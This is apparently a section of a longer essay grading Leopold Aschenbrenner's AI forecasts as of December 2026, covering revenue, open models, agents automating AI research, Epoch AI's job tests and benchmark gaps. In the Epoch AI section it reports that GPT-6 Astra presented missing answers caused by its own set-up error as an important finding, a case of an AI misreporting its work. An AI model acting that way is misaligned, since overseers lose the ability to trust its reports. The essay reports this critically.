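### Two scorecards made with AI

Two later reviews cover more of the essay, and both relied heavily on AI. For *How did Leopold do?* (2026), Harris supplied the prompts and framing, and Claude did the analysis, checking the main claims against evidence up to March 2026 with two rounds of criticism from Google's Gemini. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) used Claude to gather its evidence and estimates that AI wrote more than 30% of its text.

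The reviews agree on most points:

- Investment has run ahead of the forecast.
- Models have met expectations on benchmarks, but people haven't experienced the shocking leap that Aschenbrenner described.
- Revenue is behind.
- Open models, which anyone can download, have done much better than he expected.
- AGI by 2027 is still undecided. Harris thought it had looked implausible six months earlier, until models got much better at software engineering.

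This agreement is weak evidence because the second scorecard draws on Harris's review and Delisle's audit. It cites only Delisle for its verdict that effective compute is on track, so that verdict rests on the same mistake about the 15 months. Its author also points out that concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, which favours numerical forecasts over claims about strategy. Another review, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), finds that the forecasts about technology and infrastructure did far better than those about politics, such as a government takeover of the leading labs.

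### The dated claims in December 2026

| Claim | Due | State in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models master GPQA, a test of PhD-level science | within a generation or two | best score up from about 60% to 94% | right |
| Models think at length before answering | by 2027 | OpenAI released the first such model in September 2024 | right, and early |
| Models outpace college graduates | 2025 or 2026 | true on many tests, doubtful for whole pieces of work | partly right |
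| Models use a computer as a person does | by 2027 | agents operate browsers and software, with supervision | on track |
| AI companies reach $100 billion a year in revenue | mid-2026 | at most about $60 billion in March | probably late |
| Open models fall behind | no date | about three to six months behind | wrong so far |
| A drop-in remote worker | end of 2027 | not yet | open |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job | end of 2027 | agents finish about half of delegated tasks lasting two to four hours | open |

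The projection for GPQA is the clearest success. Experts with PhDs in the relevant field score about 80%, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* gives 94.3% for a Gemini model in May 2026.

Whether the claim about graduates has held up depends on the standard. The *Two-Year Scorecard* grades it as on track because GPT-5.4 scored about 83% on GDPval, a test of professional tasks. But it would change the grade to wrong if, by the end of 2026, leading models still can't complete most entry-level knowledge work without someone correcting the results. No published test settles that directly, though results from AI labs and Epoch AI suggest that people still have to make a lot of corrections.

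Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast may be only a few months late. He expected revenue to double every six months. At that pace, $60 billion in late March would reach $100 billion in August. But $60 billion is a generous estimate. The *Two-Year Scorecard* cites spring figures of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $20 billion for Anthropic. At the same pace, their combined $45 billion would reach $100 billion in late October.

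The miss on open models is more serious. Aschenbrenner expected secrecy about algorithms to make it much harder for open developers to compete. At a growth rate of 1 OOM a year, a lag of three to six months is only 0.25 to 0.5 OOMs of effective compute. One reader replied that open models are much further behind than this, and that investors clearly think the leading companies have a lasting advantage. Developers of open models may instead have kept up by distilling closed ones. In that case secrecy does slow them down, but selling access to a model gives away much of the advantage. The scorecard's author would reopen the verdict if the gap exceeded 18 months for two generations in a row, or if distillation explained most of the open models' performance and someone found a lasting way to block it.

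### How much AI research can AI do?

The best evidence on the researcher claim comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, measured how the company's agents perform on work its researchers give them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

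These figures reflect better agents, but they may also reflect researchers learning which jobs to give them. Success also depends strongly on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports 79% success at checking training runs, compared with 25% on complex code for running models.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's target for a full automated researcher is March 2028, three months after Aschenbrenner's deadline.

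People at OpenAI still decided what to work on, and in August high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. By November there were signs of change. Researchers told OpenAI that people had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that its coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that the agents already do a lot of useful work.

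Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude does. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, weighted by how long the work takes people, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised.

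*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, grouped them into categories, and had Claude study how staff and AI carried out each kind. A separate copy of Claude then rated the level of automation. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously. Because Claude was rating its own work, the 26% could easily be too high or too low. The rise from under 1% in six months is harder to dismiss, unless Claude's ratings also became more generous over that period.

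Neither company's figure measures the share of an AI researcher's job that AI can do. A 46% success rate on delegated tasks excludes the tasks researchers chose not to delegate, and an AI that leads a task still needs a supervisor. The *Two-Year Scorecard* would mark the 2027 forecast wrong if no system had automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by the deadline, but it hasn't yet defined that fraction. Anthropic might already have passed a threshold of 25% of work led by AI, but none of its work would count yet if the AI had to be fully autonomous.

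### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested models on jobs its staff do, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. The best models in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

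The failures often came from poor judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models rather than a mistake in the set-up. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a chart too cluttered to read.

Models may have met the easy requirements first, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that automation is 65% complete. But progress can also be sudden, because staff can hand over a task once a model reliably meets all its requirements. Epoch AI had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

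A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, so leading the index doesn't show that a model can do someone's job.

The business professor Ethan Mollick reached a similar view after using Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" AGI, which he defines as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. That definition leaves out most real jobs, which involve more than computer work. Even on those computer tasks, Mollick found areas where the model fell well behind people.

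### Do benchmarks overstate what AI can do?

Ramez Naam thinks that benchmark trends have badly misled forecasters. He cites a gap of 33 to 41 times between projected and actual task lengths for particular models. He also cites a projection that the best models in September 2026 would complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That task length is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

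OpenAI's published success rates make it possible to check this roughly. Suppose the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as tasks double in length:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(length in hours)

Here p is the chance of success, and a and b are constants. Taking 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two groups of tasks, the rates for each month give:

| Month | 2 to 4 hours | 4 to 8 hours | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
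|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The estimate of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The table also supports Naam's complaint that reliability is improving slowly, because the length at 50% success doubled about every five months while the length at 80% barely changed. This is a rough calculation from two data points per month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, so the difference between 13 and 16 minutes may not be real.

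If the length of the tasks that agents complete half the time keeps doubling every five months, it will reach 40 hours by about July 2028, roughly half a year after Aschenbrenner's deadline. An employer would want a much higher success rate from a remote worker, and these figures are no evidence that agents are close to it for week-long projects.

Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that the benchmark index may be the wrong measure to convert into task lengths. If so, the gap partly reflects a bad conversion, and models may be about as good as their scores on individual benchmarks suggest.

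Another objection is that Naam's comparison uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which may be far ahead. METR found that Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. But a lead is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so Anthropic would have to be about 20 months ahead even if task lengths doubled every four months.

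Critics also argue that some of the tasks are impossible. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't work, whereas every benchmark task has a solution. If nobody could complete 15% of OpenAI's tasks, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Removing the impossible tasks from the October calculation would more than double the length at 80% success, from 16 to 34 minutes, but this would close only a small part of a 33-fold gap.

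The most likely explanation for the rest is that benchmarks use tidy tasks that a program can grade, while real work comes with unclear goals, missing information and colleagues who change their minds. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would keep the success rate down even if the agents got much better. METR is trying to narrow the gap with harder measurements, and Kinniment and colleagues still find rapid improvement in abilities relevant to AI research.

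Naam's criticism applies most directly to forecasts based on time horizons, such as the original *AI 2027* scenario, whose projections were over 100 times the internal figures. Aschenbrenner's count doesn't use task lengths, but he did forecast agents that could work on their own for weeks, and that part of his forecast has the least support so far.

### Ahead of the forecast in mathematics

In mathematics, by contrast, models have exceeded Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected them to solve science problems that would take someone with a PhD days. OpenAI has since reported results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory, some of which specialists had been unable to solve for years.

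In October 2026, OpenAI released a set of results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs for a computer to check. People still have to check whatever a program can't. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

The same generation of models could produce new mathematics and wrongly report a fault in its own set-up as a discovery. Both results fit what is known about reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answers. They fit much less well with Aschenbrenner's progression from high-schooler to expert to colleague, which assumes that models gain abilities in the same order as people. A person who can settle an open problem in geometry can usually make a readable chart, but the models' abilities haven't developed in that order.

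### Other forecasts from the same period

Aschenbrenner quoted Dario Amodei's guess that a shortage of data would not block progress. Amodei was right that models would keep improving, but this was only a partial test of his guess because the labs relied less on larger pretraining runs than either of them expected. GPT-5 used only about 2.4 times as much training compute as GPT-4. If the labs had used 100 times as much, it would be easier to judge whether a shortage of data blocks progress.

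Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which gave a median date of 2043 for AGI, also counted OOMs, but it has done worse than Aschenbrenner's forecast because it assumed much slower growth in effective compute. Counting OOMs therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Aschenbrenner did better mainly because he assumed faster algorithmic progress and expected large gains from unhobbling.

In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was that AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs in four years. He relied more on his own judgement of what AI agents still lacked than on adding up inputs, but his date was almost the same as Aschenbrenner's.

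### Does a right forecast confirm the sum?

At Aschenbrenner's rates, effective compute would be about 3.75 OOMs above GPT-4's by December 2026, with half of the gain coming from larger training runs. The largest known run used 1.4 OOMs more compute than GPT-4 instead of the projected 1.9, and GPT-5 used only 0.4 more. Yet models met his expectations on most tests. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which he did not count in the total, compensated for much of the shortfall.

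He always expected unhobbling to matter, so this doesn't refute him. But it makes his success weak evidence for the central claim that another 5 OOMs would bring another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The nearest thing to a direct test was GPT-4.5, which relied on more pretraining and disappointed many users.

A correct forecast can be weak evidence for the explanation behind it. Suppose someone in 2024 gave a 50% chance that base effective compute would drive progress and a 50% chance that something else would, such as reinforcement learning. Suppose also that today's abilities had a 70% chance of appearing in the first case and a 50% chance in the second. Seeing those abilities should raise that person's confidence in the first explanation only from 50% to 58%. A forecaster who extrapolated benchmark scores would have made many of the same predictions without counting orders of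 magnitude.

Some of Aschenbrenner's success may also reflect inside knowledge. He worked at OpenAI until the spring of 2024, and the company released its first reasoning model that September. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* argues that long reasoning was not yet the consensus inside the labs when he wrote, and credits him with foresight. Still, because he had recently worked at the lab, his accurate guess doesn't show that an outsider could have reached it from the trend lines.

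A better test would compare models that had the same post-training but very different amounts of pretraining, on both benchmarks and real work. If each OOM of pretraining brought a steady improvement on both, that would support counting OOMs whether or not AGI arrives by the end of 2027. The labs could run this test, and may already have, but they haven't published results.
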